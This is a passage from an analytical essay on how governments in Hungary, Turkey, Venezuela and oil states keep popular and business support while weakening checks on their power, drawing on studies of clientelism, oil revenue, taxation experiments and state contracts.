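Clientelism also predates Orbán and Erdoğan. After communism, Hungarian smallholders gave trusted farmhands small loans and other favours to secure their labour at harvest time. In *The Dependence Paradox*, Messing and Durst (2026) attribute much of Fidesz's continued support in poor villages in 2026 to fear of losing patrons, but they stress that such ties have helped poor people to cope under successive regimes. One study that Szombati cites found that Roma in a north-eastern village preferred their relationship with the mayor to the insecurity of the market.

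In Turkey, Islamic parties built similar networks after winning large cities in the 1990s, and centre-right governments had their own. Esen and Gumuscu argue that the AKP's network was larger because the party had a stronger organisation, more public money and complete control over how to spend it. Governments could still lose elections under older forms of clientelism, so clientelism alone cannot explain why checks disappeared.

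### Support without consent

Benefits that officials can withdraw fit the idea that governments buy support by making people too dependent to risk a change. A worker who votes for Fidesz to keep her job has not agreed to a weaker constitutional court in return for her wage. She may strongly disapprove of what the government has done to the court. Her vote still helps the government, so it is misleading to treat election results in such villages as approval of its policies.

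Removing checks on government can also make people more dependent on officials, because a worker with fewer institutions to complain to has to take a mayor's threat more seriously. A public worker not protected by the labour code has little defence against unfair dismissal. When the ombudsman for fundamental rights criticised the treatment of Roma in Gyöngyöspata, the government at first ignored the criticism.

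Too few people did public work for this to explain most of Fidesz's support. Even at its peak, the programme employed fewer than 3 percent of Hungary's roughly eight million voters, although the workers' families also had something to lose. As with the payments in 2022, a small effect could still matter, because in 2014 Fidesz won exactly the 133 seats it needed for a two-thirds majority.

The programme shrank to 119,000 workers by January 2019, as labour shortages led the government to push people into ordinary jobs. Growth may win a government votes, but it also makes poor people less dependent on mayors by giving them other employers. Fidesz still won another two-thirds majority in 2018, while the programme was shrinking.

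## Oil-funded social programmes in Chávez's Venezuela

Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela ran social programmes, called missions, that reached far more people than Hungary's public works did. There were about 30 missions by 2008, and they cost 6 percent of the country's output in 2006, according to figures that Daguerre cites in *Antipoverty Programmes in Venezuela* (2011). Venezuelans also voted separately on Chávez and on checks on his power, which makes it easier than in Hungary to distinguish support for the leader from acceptance of their removal.

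### From the oil company to the missions

The best-known mission, Barrio Adentro, opened clinics in poor neighbourhoods. Rodríguez (2007), in *Sharing the Oil Wealth?*, counts 15,356 Cuban doctors in the programme and only 1,234 Venezuelans. Among the other missions, Mercal sold subsidised food, Robinson taught adults to read and write, and Hábitat built housing. Vuelvan Caras paid unemployed people a monthly allowance while they trained to set up cooperatives, and recruited about 355,000 of them in 2004 and 2005.

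The central government's budget and the state oil company, PDVSA, paid for the programmes. The price of oil rose from 10.57 dollars a barrel in 1998 to 87.40 dollars in November 2007. But Chávez needed control of the company before he could spend this income as he liked. In December 2002 his opponents began a national strike to force him out, and many of PDVSA's managers joined it. Lander writes in *Venezuela* that oil exports stopped for three months, that the country had to import petrol, and that losses reached about 10 billion dollars. When the strike failed, the government dismissed some 18,000 of the company's employees and put its own people in charge.

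A state oil company ordinarily pays taxes and royalties to the treasury, and the legislature decides how to spend them. Under Chávez, PDVSA also paid for missions directly. In 2005 the government set up a separate development fund, Fonden, which received money from PDVSA and the central bank and spent it mainly on large projects. Chávez created each mission by a decree that set its budget, and placed it under the presidency instead of a ministry. Paying for clinics this way therefore also weakened the legislature's control over public money. Earlier presidents had also run antipoverty programmes outside the ministries, as Daguerre points out, but they had much less to spend.

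Total social spending rose from 8.8 percent of output in 1990–91 to 11.7 percent in 2004–05. Rodríguez argues that it did not take a larger share of total government spending than under previous presidents. If so, poor Venezuelans were getting more mainly because the government had more money, not because Chávez cared more about them than his predecessors had. Families who gained a nearby clinic had little reason to care why spending had risen.

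### The missions and the recall vote of 2004

Chávez was in serious trouble when he started the missions. The share of Venezuelans in poverty rose from 39 percent in 2001 to 55 percent in 2003, after a failed coup in April 2002 and the strike. His support among the poorest had fallen from 94 percent to about 34 percent. The 1999 constitution allowed a recall vote halfway through a president's term if a fifth of voters signed a petition, and Chávez would reach that point in August 2003.

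According to a critical column from the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, Chávez later said in a speech that he had telephoned Fidel Castro in desperation and that Castro had offered him 20,000 Cubans to strengthen the social programmes. The government began the missions in 2002–03 but received the extra oil revenue only from 2004, so Daguerre thinks it is a mistake to explain them by the oil boom. Chávez needed votes before he had the money, and the boom then allowed him to expand them.

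The electoral council, which the supreme court had appointed with a pro-government majority, also gave him time. It rejected a petition with 2.8 million signatures because people had signed it before the halfway point of his term. The opposition collected nearly 3.5 million more in late 2003, but the council would not accept 1.2 million of these until the signers confirmed them in May 2004. The vote took place on 15 August, a year after the earliest possible date for submitting a petition.

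Chávez would probably have lost an earlier recall vote. In a May 2004 poll reproduced in Heidelberg University's *Political Polls in Venezuela* (2005), 57 percent of likely voters wanted to remove him and 43 percent wanted him to stay. Three months later he won with 59 percent. If the missions caused much of this change, they had time to do so only because a friendly electoral council had delayed the vote.

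The economy was also recovering fast from the strike, which would have helped any president. The mission Identidad gave identity cards to people who had never had them, allowing them to vote for the first time, and a poll of likely voters may have missed many of them. An opposition spokesman called the referendum result a "gigantic fraud" in The Christian Science Monitor's *Chávez declares referendum victory, but is battle over?*, and the group that had organised the petition said its exit polls differed sharply from the official count. International observers accepted the result.

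The government campaigned on the slogan "Don't let them take your missions", appealing to the same fear of the next government that Esen and Gumuscu describe in Turkey. The opposition eventually promised to keep the main missions.

The recall vote was on whether Chávez should stay, so his victory does not mean that Venezuelans approved of his treatment of the courts. The legislature passed the law enlarging the supreme court in May 2004, the same month that the poll showed him losing. At that point, no majority had given its consent in return for the missions. The August victory kept Chávez's side in power long enough to fill the new seats that December.

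### Need or votes

Penfold-Becerra (2007), in *Clientelism and Social Funds*, used data on how the government distributed resources from several missions around the country. He concluded that the missions carried oil income to the very poor, but that the government also directed money to where it needed votes. He attributes this political use to closer electoral competition and to institutions too weak to restrain the government.

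Penfold-Becerra calls this clientelism, but the distribution of money between places cannot show that anyone lost a benefit for voting against the government. If the government opens a clinic to win votes in a neighbourhood, opposition supporters who live there can still use it.

Comparing recipients with other people has a different weakness. People who already support the government may be more willing to enrol in its programmes, so a mission could be open to everyone and still enrol mostly Chávez supporters. Rodríguez (2024), in *How Clientelism Works*, avoids this problem by using an unexpected election, the 2022 rerun of the governor's race in the state of Barinas. He estimates that the rerun made voters there more likely to receive government assistance. This is good evidence that officials time help to suit elections, but it comes from long after Chávez's death. *Social Policy in Venezuela's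 Bolivarian Revolution* (2026) describes broad protection during the oil boom, with more political targeting only after oil revenues had collapsed.

The missions were political in other ways from the beginning. Their managers owed their posts to their political affiliation and could lose them at any time. In November 2004 Chávez told mayors and governors to visit mission classes every night, and said that the students in each classroom should organise politically. In the same speech, abridged in *El destino superior de los pueblos latinoamericanos y el gran salto adelante* (Chávez and Dieterich 2007), he forbade parties to send officials lists of people to hire, and said that the way to end poverty was to give power to the poor.

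People who work without contracts or unions often do not vote, and a sympathetic account from The Next System Project argues that Chávez's government designed its programmes flexibly to bring them into politics. Defenders of the government in LASA Forum quote an official of the Inter-American Development Bank who thought that the missions struck at the "heart of exclusion". Hawkins, Rosas and Johnson, in *The misiones of the Chávez government*, treat the difference between real participation and clientelism as a matter of degree.

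If the supporters are right, many poor Venezuelans may not have felt they were giving anything up. The old parties had spent oil money mostly on the middle class, and the courts and legislature of that period had done little for people such as street vendors without identity cards. These people could think that a president who sent them doctors and registered them to vote had made the country more democratic. Like some Turkish voters in 2010, they would have supported the government because they approved of its changes, rather than accepting those changes in return for benefits.

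### How much the missions achieved

In October 2005 the government declared Venezuela free of illiteracy and announced that its Robinson programme had taught 1,482,543 people to read and write. Ortega and Rodríguez (2008) checked this claim against the government's own household surveys in *Freed from Illiteracy?*. In early 2003, before the programme began, about 1.11 million people over 15 had said they could not read and write, fewer than the government later claimed to have taught. In late 2005 there were still 1.02 million, a fall of only about 92,000.

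Even that small fall may not have been due to Robinson, since literacy had been rising for decades as better-educated generations replaced older ones. Ortega and Rodríguez therefore estimated how literacy in each age group would have changed if the trends since 1975 had continued, and compared states with each other. They found at most a small positive effect, and many of their estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The most favourable estimate in Rodríguez's 2007 presentation was about 51,000 additional literate people.

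Rosnick and Weisbrot (2008) replied that the survey was too crude to measure the programme's effect and that the statistical tests could not rule out a large one. Their criticism of the survey is fair, because people reported their own literacy. A man who could sign his name might have called himself literate in 2003 and still learned a lot in class. But this does not support the claim that illiteracy had disappeared, because a million people still told interviewers that they could not read.

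The evidence on health and incomes is no clearer. Rodríguez found no sign that Barrio Adentro had sped up the fall in infant mortality, though this is a narrow measure of clinics that may also treat conditions such as high blood pressure. Poverty fell from 43 percent in early 1999 to 27.5 percent in early 2007, but Rodríguez thinks economic growth explains this. He reports that inequality rose between 2000 and 2005, while the United Nations figures Daguerre uses show a fall between 2002 and 2006.

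The missions could have won many votes despite their weak results, because people may have valued the attention or the cash. Officials admitted to Daguerre that most people had joined Vuelvan Caras for the monthly allowance, and the cooperatives it produced could seldom survive without subsidies. The programme failed as a way of creating businesses, but it did get oil money to unemployed people for as long as the government paid.

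### The price of signing

The government also penalised people who had tried to remove Chávez. More than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of the three petitions against him in 2002 and 2003. In October 2003 Chávez warned on national television that everyone who signed would leave their name, identity card number and fingerprint. A billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." Luis Tascón, a pro-government legislator, put the signers' names on his website.

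In the spring of 2004 someone turned the list from the third petition into a computer program called Maisanta, which covered all 12.4 million registered voters. Officials could type in a person's identity card number and see whether that person had signed and, for several of the missions, whether they took part. The program spread through government offices after Chávez won the recall vote, and there were soon stories of people losing their jobs because of it.

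Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used the database to measure the punishment. They matched voters to people in the national household survey by sex, date of birth and neighbourhood, giving a sample of 145,937 people surveyed between 1997 and 2006. They compared signers with non-signers before and after the recall vote. Before 2002, signers earned about 9.5 percent more than non-signers because more of them were educated and had formal jobs, so the test was whether this gap changed.

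The gap between signers and non-signers was stable until 2004. In 2005 and 2006 signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to those of non-signers, and their employment rate fell by 1.5 percentage points (1.3 in the published version, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues 2011). Signers became less likely to work for the state and more likely to have informal jobs, which are usually worse paid and less secure.

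Non-signers with similar schooling, or in the same occupations and industries, suffered no such loss, which suggests that the cause was not a wider economic change that hurt the kind of people who signed. The best evidence that the list itself mattered is that people who had signed the third petition, and so appeared in Maisanta, lost 8 to 9 percent of their earnings, while those who had signed only the earlier petitions lost nothing.

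Some details fit less well. Most of the shift into informal work was already visible in 2003–04, before the program was in wide use. Tascón's website, which had made the names public by then, could have caused some of this shift, but so could the strike. In a separate survey of 1,248 people in 2008, 13 percent had changed jobs since 2002, and about a tenth of these said politics was part of the reason. That is little more than 1 percent of everyone surveyed. About a third of adults had signed, so this small group could hardly account for an average loss of 5 percent among all signers. Others may have missed promotions without changing jobs, or never learned why an employer turned them down.

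These losses came after the recall vote, so they cannot explain its result, but they do affect how to interpret the quiet that followed. A clerk who had watched a colleague lose a ministry job would hesitate to sign another petition, whatever she thought of the missions, and her silence would be acquiescence out of fear. The losses also weaken the argument that the missions were part of a more inclusive democracy, because the government punished people for using the right to a recall vote that Chávez's own constitution had given them.

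### Two votes on presidential power

In December 2007, seven months after his government closed the broadcaster RCTV, Chávez asked voters to approve a long list of constitutional changes. He wanted to abolish presidential term limits, lengthen the term from six years to seven and gain wider emergency powers. The proposal also offered material benefits, including a shorter working day and social security for informal workers. The table gives the official results of this referendum and the other main votes.

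| Vote | For Chávez or his proposal | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2004: recall | 5.8 million | 4.0 million | 59% |
| December 2006: presidential election | 7.3 million | 4.3 million (main rival) | 63% |
| December 2007: constitutional changes | 4.4 million | 4.5 million | 49% |
| February 2009: end of term limits | 6.3 million | 5.2 million | 55% |

Nearly three million fewer people voted for the changes in 2007 than had voted for Chávez a year earlier, but the vote against him grew by only about 200,000, so most of the missing voters must have stayed at home. They had been willing to re-elect him but not to turn out to give him more power, even with oil close to 90 dollars a barrel. Acemoglu and colleagues would expect voters to give up checks more readily when the state has more revenue from natural resources, but that did not happen in this vote.

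Lucia (2007) explains the defeat in *A Fat Man in a Palace*, a post on the opposition blog Caracas Chronicles. Lucia argues that voters in the political centre had always backed Chávez for the oil money and the missions, despite his ideology, so the benefits had won votes only for Chávez himself. This is an opponent's view, but it fits the figures well.

Another possibility is that the benefits had stopped working. Despite the high oil price, price controls had led to severe shortages of milk, black beans and other staples, and Rodríguez thinks that economic problems may have played an important part in the defeat. *Post-Referendum Blues* (Toro 2008), another post on the same blog, cites a late-December poll in which only 30 percent of Venezuelans expressed confidence in Chávez, and passes on the suggestion that the missions had largely collapsed. The poll came after the referendum, though,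 so the defeat itself may have lowered his standing. If shortages kept people at home, the vote is weaker evidence of how much they valued checks, because they were being asked to give up more checks in return for fewer benefits.

Politics mattered too. Students had taken to the streets over the closing of RCTV, and González Fabre (2009) argues that they encouraged opponents disheartened by the 2006 election. Chávez had also angered some of his allies by ordering the parties that supported him to merge into one. Even Tascón, who had published the signers' names, said that the movement needed a more pluralistic path to reform (Michigan Public, 2007).

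Fourteen months later, voters approved the end of term limits by 55 to 45 percent. The question was much narrower this time, and the change also applied to governors and mayors, which gave them their own reason to turn out voters. Supporters could also see the change as giving voters more choice, since Chávez would still have to win each election. Without it, he would have had to leave office in early 2013, so anyone who believed that the missions depended on him had a direct reason to remove this check.

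Venezuelans refused Chávez more power near the top of the oil boom but granted it in February 2009, after the world price had fallen from more than 140 dollars a barrel the previous July to about 40. This timing casts doubt on the idea that they simply gave their consent in exchange for oil money. But Chávez announced spending cuts and a higher sales tax only in March, five weeks after the vote, and most households had probably not yet felt the fall when they voted.

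## Resource revenue and the demand for accountability

Oil paid for most of Venezuela's missions, so Chávez could expand them without first persuading taxpayers to fund them. According to a long-standing theory about oil states, people who pay little tax have less reason to ask what happens to public money, and a government that does not need their taxes can more easily ignore them.

### The rentier state and its mechanisms

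Economists use "rent" for income from something above the cost of producing it. A barrel of oil that costs 10 dollars to extract and sells for 70 yields 60 dollars of rent. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) credits Hussein Mahdavy with the modern idea of the rentier state. In a 1970 study of Iran, Mahdavy defined it as a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the state must receive the rents directly, and that only a few people earn them while everyone else distributes or spends them.

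Most countries that export crops do not meet these conditions, because farming yields little rent, employs many people and pays private growers first. Exporters of diamonds or copper can meet them.

Scholars have proposed several ways such income could protect a government. One is that low taxes weaken people's demand for a say in how they are governed. Historians have argued that the subjects of early modern England and France demanded representation when their monarchs tried to raise taxes. Similarly, pressure for representation grew in Jordan in the 1980s after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad fell. But the political scientist John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxes had worked this way in the Middle East, where heavy taxation had caused revolts without leading to demands for democracy.

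Oil money can also pay for jobs, subsidies and favours, which may satisfy people who would otherwise want change. Governments can use it to keep businesses and civic groups dependent on them, so that few organisations can make demands. Or they can spend it on soldiers and police, in which case people may want democracy as much as anyone else but be unable to get it.

Finally, the state depends less on its people's work. Economic growth usually requires educated workers with specialised skills, who are hard to replace and so can bargain with those in power. An oil field can make a country rich without creating many such workers.

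Only the spending on jobs and favours resembles buying support. People who pay no tax may take no interest in the budget without feeling grateful to the government, and fear of the police doesn't mean they agree with how they are ruled.

### A strike in two invented states

Suppose two governments each spend 100 a year, including 30 on the police and army. One gets most of its money from income tax and the other from oil. Their citizens then go on strike against the government, and taxable income falls by 40 percent in both countries.

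| | Tax-funded state | Oil-funded state |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax before the strike | 90 | 10 |
| Oil revenue | 10 | 90 |
| Total revenue during the strike | 64 | 96 |
| Left after paying the police and army | 34 | 66 |

Before the strike, both governments had 70 left for pensions, schools and everything else. The tax-funded government now has less than half of that, so it has to make deep cuts, borrow or reach an agreement with the strikers. The oil-funded government can spend almost as much as before, and a rise of less than 5 percent in the oil price would cover its loss.

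The oil-funded government is much more exposed to the few people who run the wells and ports. If they stopped work, it could lose up to 90, which is why the strike at Venezuela's state oil company was so dangerous to Chávez. It is also exposed to the world market, since it would lose 45 if the oil price halved. Any large income that needs few workers, possibly including revenue from AI, would similarly make a government depend less on the public and more on other sources.

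A government that must win fair elections needs votes, however it raises its money. The source of its revenue should therefore matter most after it has made elections unfair, when strikes, protests and refusing to pay taxes are among the few ways left to pressure it.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He measured each country's reliance on oil by its fuel exports as a share of its output, and rated its democracy from 0 to 10. He then estimated how reliance on oil affected that rating five years later, accounting for the country's income, the Muslim share of its population, its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and its earlier democracy rating.

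By this estimate, relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did lowered a country's rating by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products had no such effect, as the theory predicts. Oil also seemed to do more harm in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people with an average income of 800 dollars, a new oil field with exports of 10 billion dollars a year would lower the rating by 0.93 points. If the average income were 8,000 dollars, the rating would fall by only 0.16 points.

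Ross had less success in explaining the link. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and allowing for military spending reduced it by 6 percent. These are crude measures of complicated processes, and they leave most of the link unexplained. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years, which suggests that people who object to a tax rise do so right away.

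Comparing countries in this way can make the effects of their history look like effects of oil. Ruling families governed much of the Arabian Peninsula before anyone found oil there, and might have kept power without it. One remedy is to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of its permanent features. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a significant effect.

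In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the same kind of comparison over a much longer period, from 1800 to 2006. They found no evidence that oil made countries less democratic, and some of their estimates suggested that it made them more democratic. They also looked individually at 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Only eight tended to be less democratic when their resource income was higher.

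In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied to Haber and Menaldo, using the same data to argue that oil began to protect dictatorships only around 1980, because foreign companies had previously kept much of the profit. In the 1970s governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. According to one study they cite, governments received about half of oil profits in the early 1960s, but expropriation had raised their share to 98 percent by 1974. Rentier theory is about what governments do with this money, so it gives little reason to expect an effect before they had it. Yet about 175 of the years Haber and Menaldo studied came before this change, and only about 30 after it.

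Andersen and Ross also objected to judging oil states only by their own past. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil did so faster, so oil may still have slowed democratization.

From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. From 1981 to 2002, the annual chance of a transition to democracy was 3.70 percent without oil and 1.56 percent with it. Over a decade, this is a chance of about 31 percent without oil and 15 percent with it.

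The choice of period therefore explains much of the disagreement. Andersen and Ross let the effect of oil change around 1980 and found that oil reduced democracy afterwards, even when they controlled for each country's permanent features. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the year chosen for the change. An increase in oil income of about 2,600 dollars per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is set at 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is set at 1984.

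They also admit that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Many countries that became democratic around 1990 were former Soviet allies in Eastern Europe with little oil, and the withdrawal of Soviet support may explain their transitions better than their lack of oil.

This evidence mostly concerns dictatorships that fail to become democracies, whereas Turkey, Hungary and Venezuela already held competitive elections. Andersen and Ross note that other studies found no average effect of oil on existing democracies. Ross's later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), also makes the narrower claim that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last longer.

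*Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, however, reports the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. One possible reason is that a state with oil can help the poor without taxing the rich, who then have less to fear from elections. Oil is therefore a weak explanation for why Venezuelans let Chávez remove checks on his power, but a better one for how a government can stay in power once those checks are gone.

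### Do taxpayers watch the government more closely?

Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, tested whether paying tax changes how people think about their government, which national statistics cannot show. The study involved 1,863 adults in Blora, a poor Indonesian district with oil and gas, in the months before a local election in 2010.

Canvassers visited people at home, paid them a small sum for taking part and asked them to plan how they would spend it. A random half received 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, but then had to hand over 4,000 as a simulated tax to the district government. The canvassers stressed to this group how much of the district's budget came from taxes. The other half received 10,000 rupiah, paid nothing, and heard that most of the budget came from central government and natural resources. Both groups ended up with 10,000 rupiah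 and heard about a budget of the same size.

Of those who paid the tax, 81 percent were interested in learning more about how the district spent its money, compared with 76 percent of those who did not pay it. This five-point gap is about half the gap between people who had finished primary school and people who had not.

Saying yes to a canvasser takes little effort, so Paler also gave everyone a postcard on which they could tell the district government that they were satisfied or that they wanted it to do better. They had to walk about ten minutes on average to post it. Here the tax made no difference, and 78 percent of taxpayers and 79 percent of the others returned the card.

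Paler also told a random half of each group how the district had spent its budget. Only about 30 percent had gone to programmes and services for the public, much less than people had believed. This information raised interest in the budget by 7 or 8 points, whether or not people had paid the tax.

It also changed what they wrote on the postcards. Among people who had not heard the news, the share demanding improvement minus the share who were satisfied was six points higher for taxpayers than for non-taxpayers. Among those who had heard it, taxpayers and non-taxpayers did not differ significantly, mainly because non-taxpayers had become more critical.

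The people who paid no tax were therefore quiet partly because they knew little about the budget, and information about it could create some of the demand for accountability that taxes are supposed to create. This gives a government that relies on oil revenue a reason to control the press. *Resource curse in autocracies* (Zakharov, 2018) cites research that links resource wealth to less media freedom, but only in authoritarian states.

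The experiment may understate the effect of taxes, because 93 percent of participants came from households that had paid some tax in the previous year, so the group that paid nothing to the canvasser was not really untaxed. It could also overstate the effect if people resent losing money they have just received more than they resent a familiar tax. Researchers who reran the data from the published version, *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013), reproduced seven of the eight claims they examined, according to FORRT's entry on the paper in a register of replications.

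A later experiment used a real tax. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent collectors to ask for property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The economist Jonathan Weigel reported in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) that almost 12 percent of owners there paid, compared with almost nobody elsewhere. Residents of these neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of nearly a third.

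Unlike the postcards in Blora, this is evidence that taxation can lead people to do something that takes time and money. Since most owners in the taxed neighbourhoods never paid, the government's attempt to tax them may have mattered more than the payment. But the state had barely taxed these residents before, so the effect may be smaller where taxes are routine.

Even if paying taxes makes people demand more of their government, a resource windfall does not always lower taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compared neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform that gave some of them income from natural resources. The districts that gained income spent more but did not lower local taxes. If their residents became less critical of local government, the extra spending would be a better explanation than lower taxes.

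### Norway and Botswana

In 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 percent of Norway's output, not far below Venezuela's 19 percent. Botswana relied on minerals, mainly diamonds, more heavily than any other country on Ross's list, with exports worth 35 percent of output. Yet Norway and Botswana both kept holding competitive elections.

A common explanation is that the outcome depends on the institutions a country has before the money arrives. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when companies found oil off its coast in 1969. Its government now puts its oil revenue into a national investment fund, and since 2001 a fiscal guideline has limited withdrawals to roughly the fund's expected return. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so the state still depends on their work, and parliament has to approve how much oil money the government spends.

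Zakharov uses a simple model to explain why limits on a ruler's time in office could make such a difference. In it, a ruler divides the state's revenue between developing the economy and keeping himself in power. He still cares about the economy if he is out of office, and each improvement in it matters more to him then because he no longer enjoys the other benefits of ruling.

A ruler with no limit on his time in office can keep buying security in office at a steady price. An oil boom lets him buy more, and as he becomes less likely to lose office, he cares less about development and may spend less on it than before the boom. If courts, legislatures or succession rules make each further gain in security more expensive, he spends at least some of the new money on development instead. Mexico's long-ruling party, for example, limited each president to a single six-year term, and the country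 became democratic after an oil boom that began in 1974.

In the model, these limits are fixed. This is its main weakness as an account of executive aggrandizement, because a popular president can use a resource boom to win the votes he needs to abolish the limits, as Chávez did with term limits.

Botswana is a harder case for the institutional explanation than Norway. Prospectors found its first large diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence, so its elected institutions were almost new. Scholars often point to older customs instead, such as village assemblies where people could criticise their chiefs. But it is easy to find good institutions in the past of any country that turned out well. Venezuela had four decades of competitive elections before Chávez, so by the same reasoning it should have been fairly safe.

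Botswana also kept the same party in government from independence until 2024, when voters removed it during a slump in the diamond trade. Its repeated victories are consistent with diamond money having won it support, but its peaceful departure shows that voters could still remove it.

### Taxes and subsidy cuts in the Gulf

After oil prices fell in 2014, several Gulf monarchies began to withdraw benefits and collect taxes, which tested the theory in reverse. If people had stayed out of politics in return for cheap fuel and low taxes, they should have started to demand a say in government.

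Saudi Arabia raised petrol prices by 50 percent or more at the end of 2015 and cut the allowances of state employees in September 2016. It introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in January 2018 and tripled the rate in July 2020. Saudis still have no elected national legislature, and no large movement for one appeared. Power became more concentrated over these years, as Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman took control of most areas of policy and the authorities arrested critics, clerics and businessmen.

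This counts against the idea that taxation by itself produces effective demands for representation. But the government seems to have worried about discontent and responded with money instead of political rights. It restored the allowances in April 2017, after seven months, and announced extra monthly payments for state employees within days of introducing the new tax. Repression also makes the absence of protest hard to interpret, since Saudis who objected had good reason to keep quiet.

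Kuwaitis could object through an elected parliament. After the government raised petrol prices in September 2016, the dispute helped bring about an early election that November, in which opposition candidates won nearly half of the 50 elected seats. Kuwait did not follow Saudi Arabia in introducing a value-added tax. However, the parliament had been assertive for decades while Kuwaitis paid almost no tax, so they had not needed to be taxpayers to make demands. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

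Oman introduced a value-added tax in April 2021. Protests broke out the next month, but the protesters mainly wanted work, and the sultan responded by promising up to 32,000 jobs. In 2025 Oman approved the Gulf's first personal income tax, which is due to start in 2028 and will apply only to people with high incomes. Most Omanis will not pay it, so it will be only a limited test of whether income tax makes citizens demand a say in government.

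## State contracts and the loyalty of business owners

Turkey and Hungary have little oil, so their governments depend on private companies for many jobs and much of their tax revenue. The owners of large companies can also resist a government in ways that few voters can, by paying for an opposition campaign, running a newspaper that investigates ministers, or moving their money abroad.

Business owners are free to finance an opposition party only if the government cannot easily ruin them. A shoe manufacturer with thousands of customers could do so and lose few sales, while a road builder whose only large customer is the state could lose the whole business.

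Business owners are too few for their own votes to matter, so the contracts they receive can affect public support only indirectly, through the newspapers the owners buy, the money they donate and the projects they build.

### How the exchange works

A government that wants loyal business owners first needs the power to choose who gets its money. In an open tender, any qualified company can bid, and the cheapest acceptable offer usually wins. If the law allows restricted tenders, officials can choose which companies may bid and steer contracts to owners who support the government. State banks can also lend those owners money to expand, while tax inspectors may investigate owners who criticize the government.

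In return for state contracts, friendly owners can give the government the donations and media support that Esen and Gumuscu include in their "triangular dependency", or stay silent when it attacks the courts. Such agreements can be unwritten, so researchers seldom find direct proof of them. Instead, they look for changes with no ordinary business explanation, such as a newspaper's state advertising doubling in the month a friend of the prime minister buys the paper.

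### Contracts in Turkey

A month after the AKP won the 2002 election, Erdoğan said he would not leave the building of 15,000 kilometres of highway to 60 firms. Esen and Gumuscu interpret this as a plan to move contracts to loyal businesses, though he could also have meant that he wanted more competition.

The AKP's changes to the procurement law fit their interpretation better. Turkey had recently adopted a new law under the influence of the European Union, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The AKP amended it more than 150 times according to Gürakar's *Politics of Favoritism in Public Procurement in Turkey*, and almost 200 times according to *How Erdoğan Rules Through Crisis* (Aydın-Düzgit, Kutlay and Keyman, 2023). Some amendments exempted state bodies from the law. Restricted and negotiated tenders increasingly replaced open ones, mainly in energy, construction and education.

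Gürakar examined 49,355 large contracts from 2004 to 2011. Companies with political connections won 40 percent of them. Local firms, most of which had informal ties to the AKP through its branches or town halls, won another 45 percent. The local firms' share is weaker evidence of favouritism, because a local builder may win local work by being nearby.

In 2008 parliament let officials use restricted tenders for construction projects above a certain estimated cost, which allows a better test. Meyersson and Gürakar studied construction contracts from 2005 to 2011 and found that companies connected to the AKP won just under 40 percent of the contracts awarded without open bidding before the change, and more than 70 percent afterwards (Meyersson 2016, *Has the AKP facilitated cronyism through public procurement reforms in Turkey?*). Their share of contracts from open tenders hardly changed.

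Connected companies might have done better after 2008 because they were larger and the projects had grown. To rule this out, the researchers also compared projects on either side of the cost limit, which should have been similar except for the rules that applied to them. They found that giving officials more discretion raised the cost of a project and the chance that a connected company would win it.

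The definition of a connection is broad enough to include any company in a business association close to the AKP, as well as party officials and their relatives. This helps explain why connected firms were already winning about 55 percent of all construction contracts before 2008. The change in their share after the new rule is therefore better evidence of favouritism than the total share.

Many of the largest projects were public-private partnerships, in which a company builds and runs something like a bridge while the state carries part of the risk. In a hypothetical case, the state guarantees a company toll income from 40,000 cars a day at 10 dollars each. If only 15,000 cars cross the bridge, the state owes the company 250,000 dollars a day.

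Turkey signed about $156 billion of such partnerships between 1990 and 2022, 74 percent of it from 2011 onwards. Only Brazil, India and China had more. Five Turkish companies close to the government were among the top investors in such projects across all low- and middle-income countries between 1990 and 2018. Aydın-Düzgit and colleagues argue that the partnerships helped Erdoğan by making business owners loyal and giving voters new airports, roads and hospitals to credit him with.

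### Doğan's fine and Demirören's loan

The Doğan group owned the newspaper Hürriyet, the news channel CNN Türk and several other leading outlets. In 2008 its newspapers reported on government corruption, and Erdoğan urged his supporters to boycott them. The tax authorities fined the group 490 million dollars in February 2009, according to the International Press Institute's *IPI concerned about tax fine against Turkish media group*. That September they imposed a second penalty of 3.75 billion lira, or about 2.5 billion dollars. Trend, a news agency, reported that Doğan's total assets were then worth about 2.9 billion.

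The group denied any wrongdoing, and the government denied that it was trying to silence critics. A European Commission spokesman said that press freedom is at stake when a penalty is large enough to threaten a whole press group, according to The National's *Politics intrudes on media in Turkey*.

A court cancelled the February fine, and after negotiations the government forgave most of the rest. But the penalties could still affect the group's journalism, because its owners had to bargain over their company's survival with the government their newspapers were covering.

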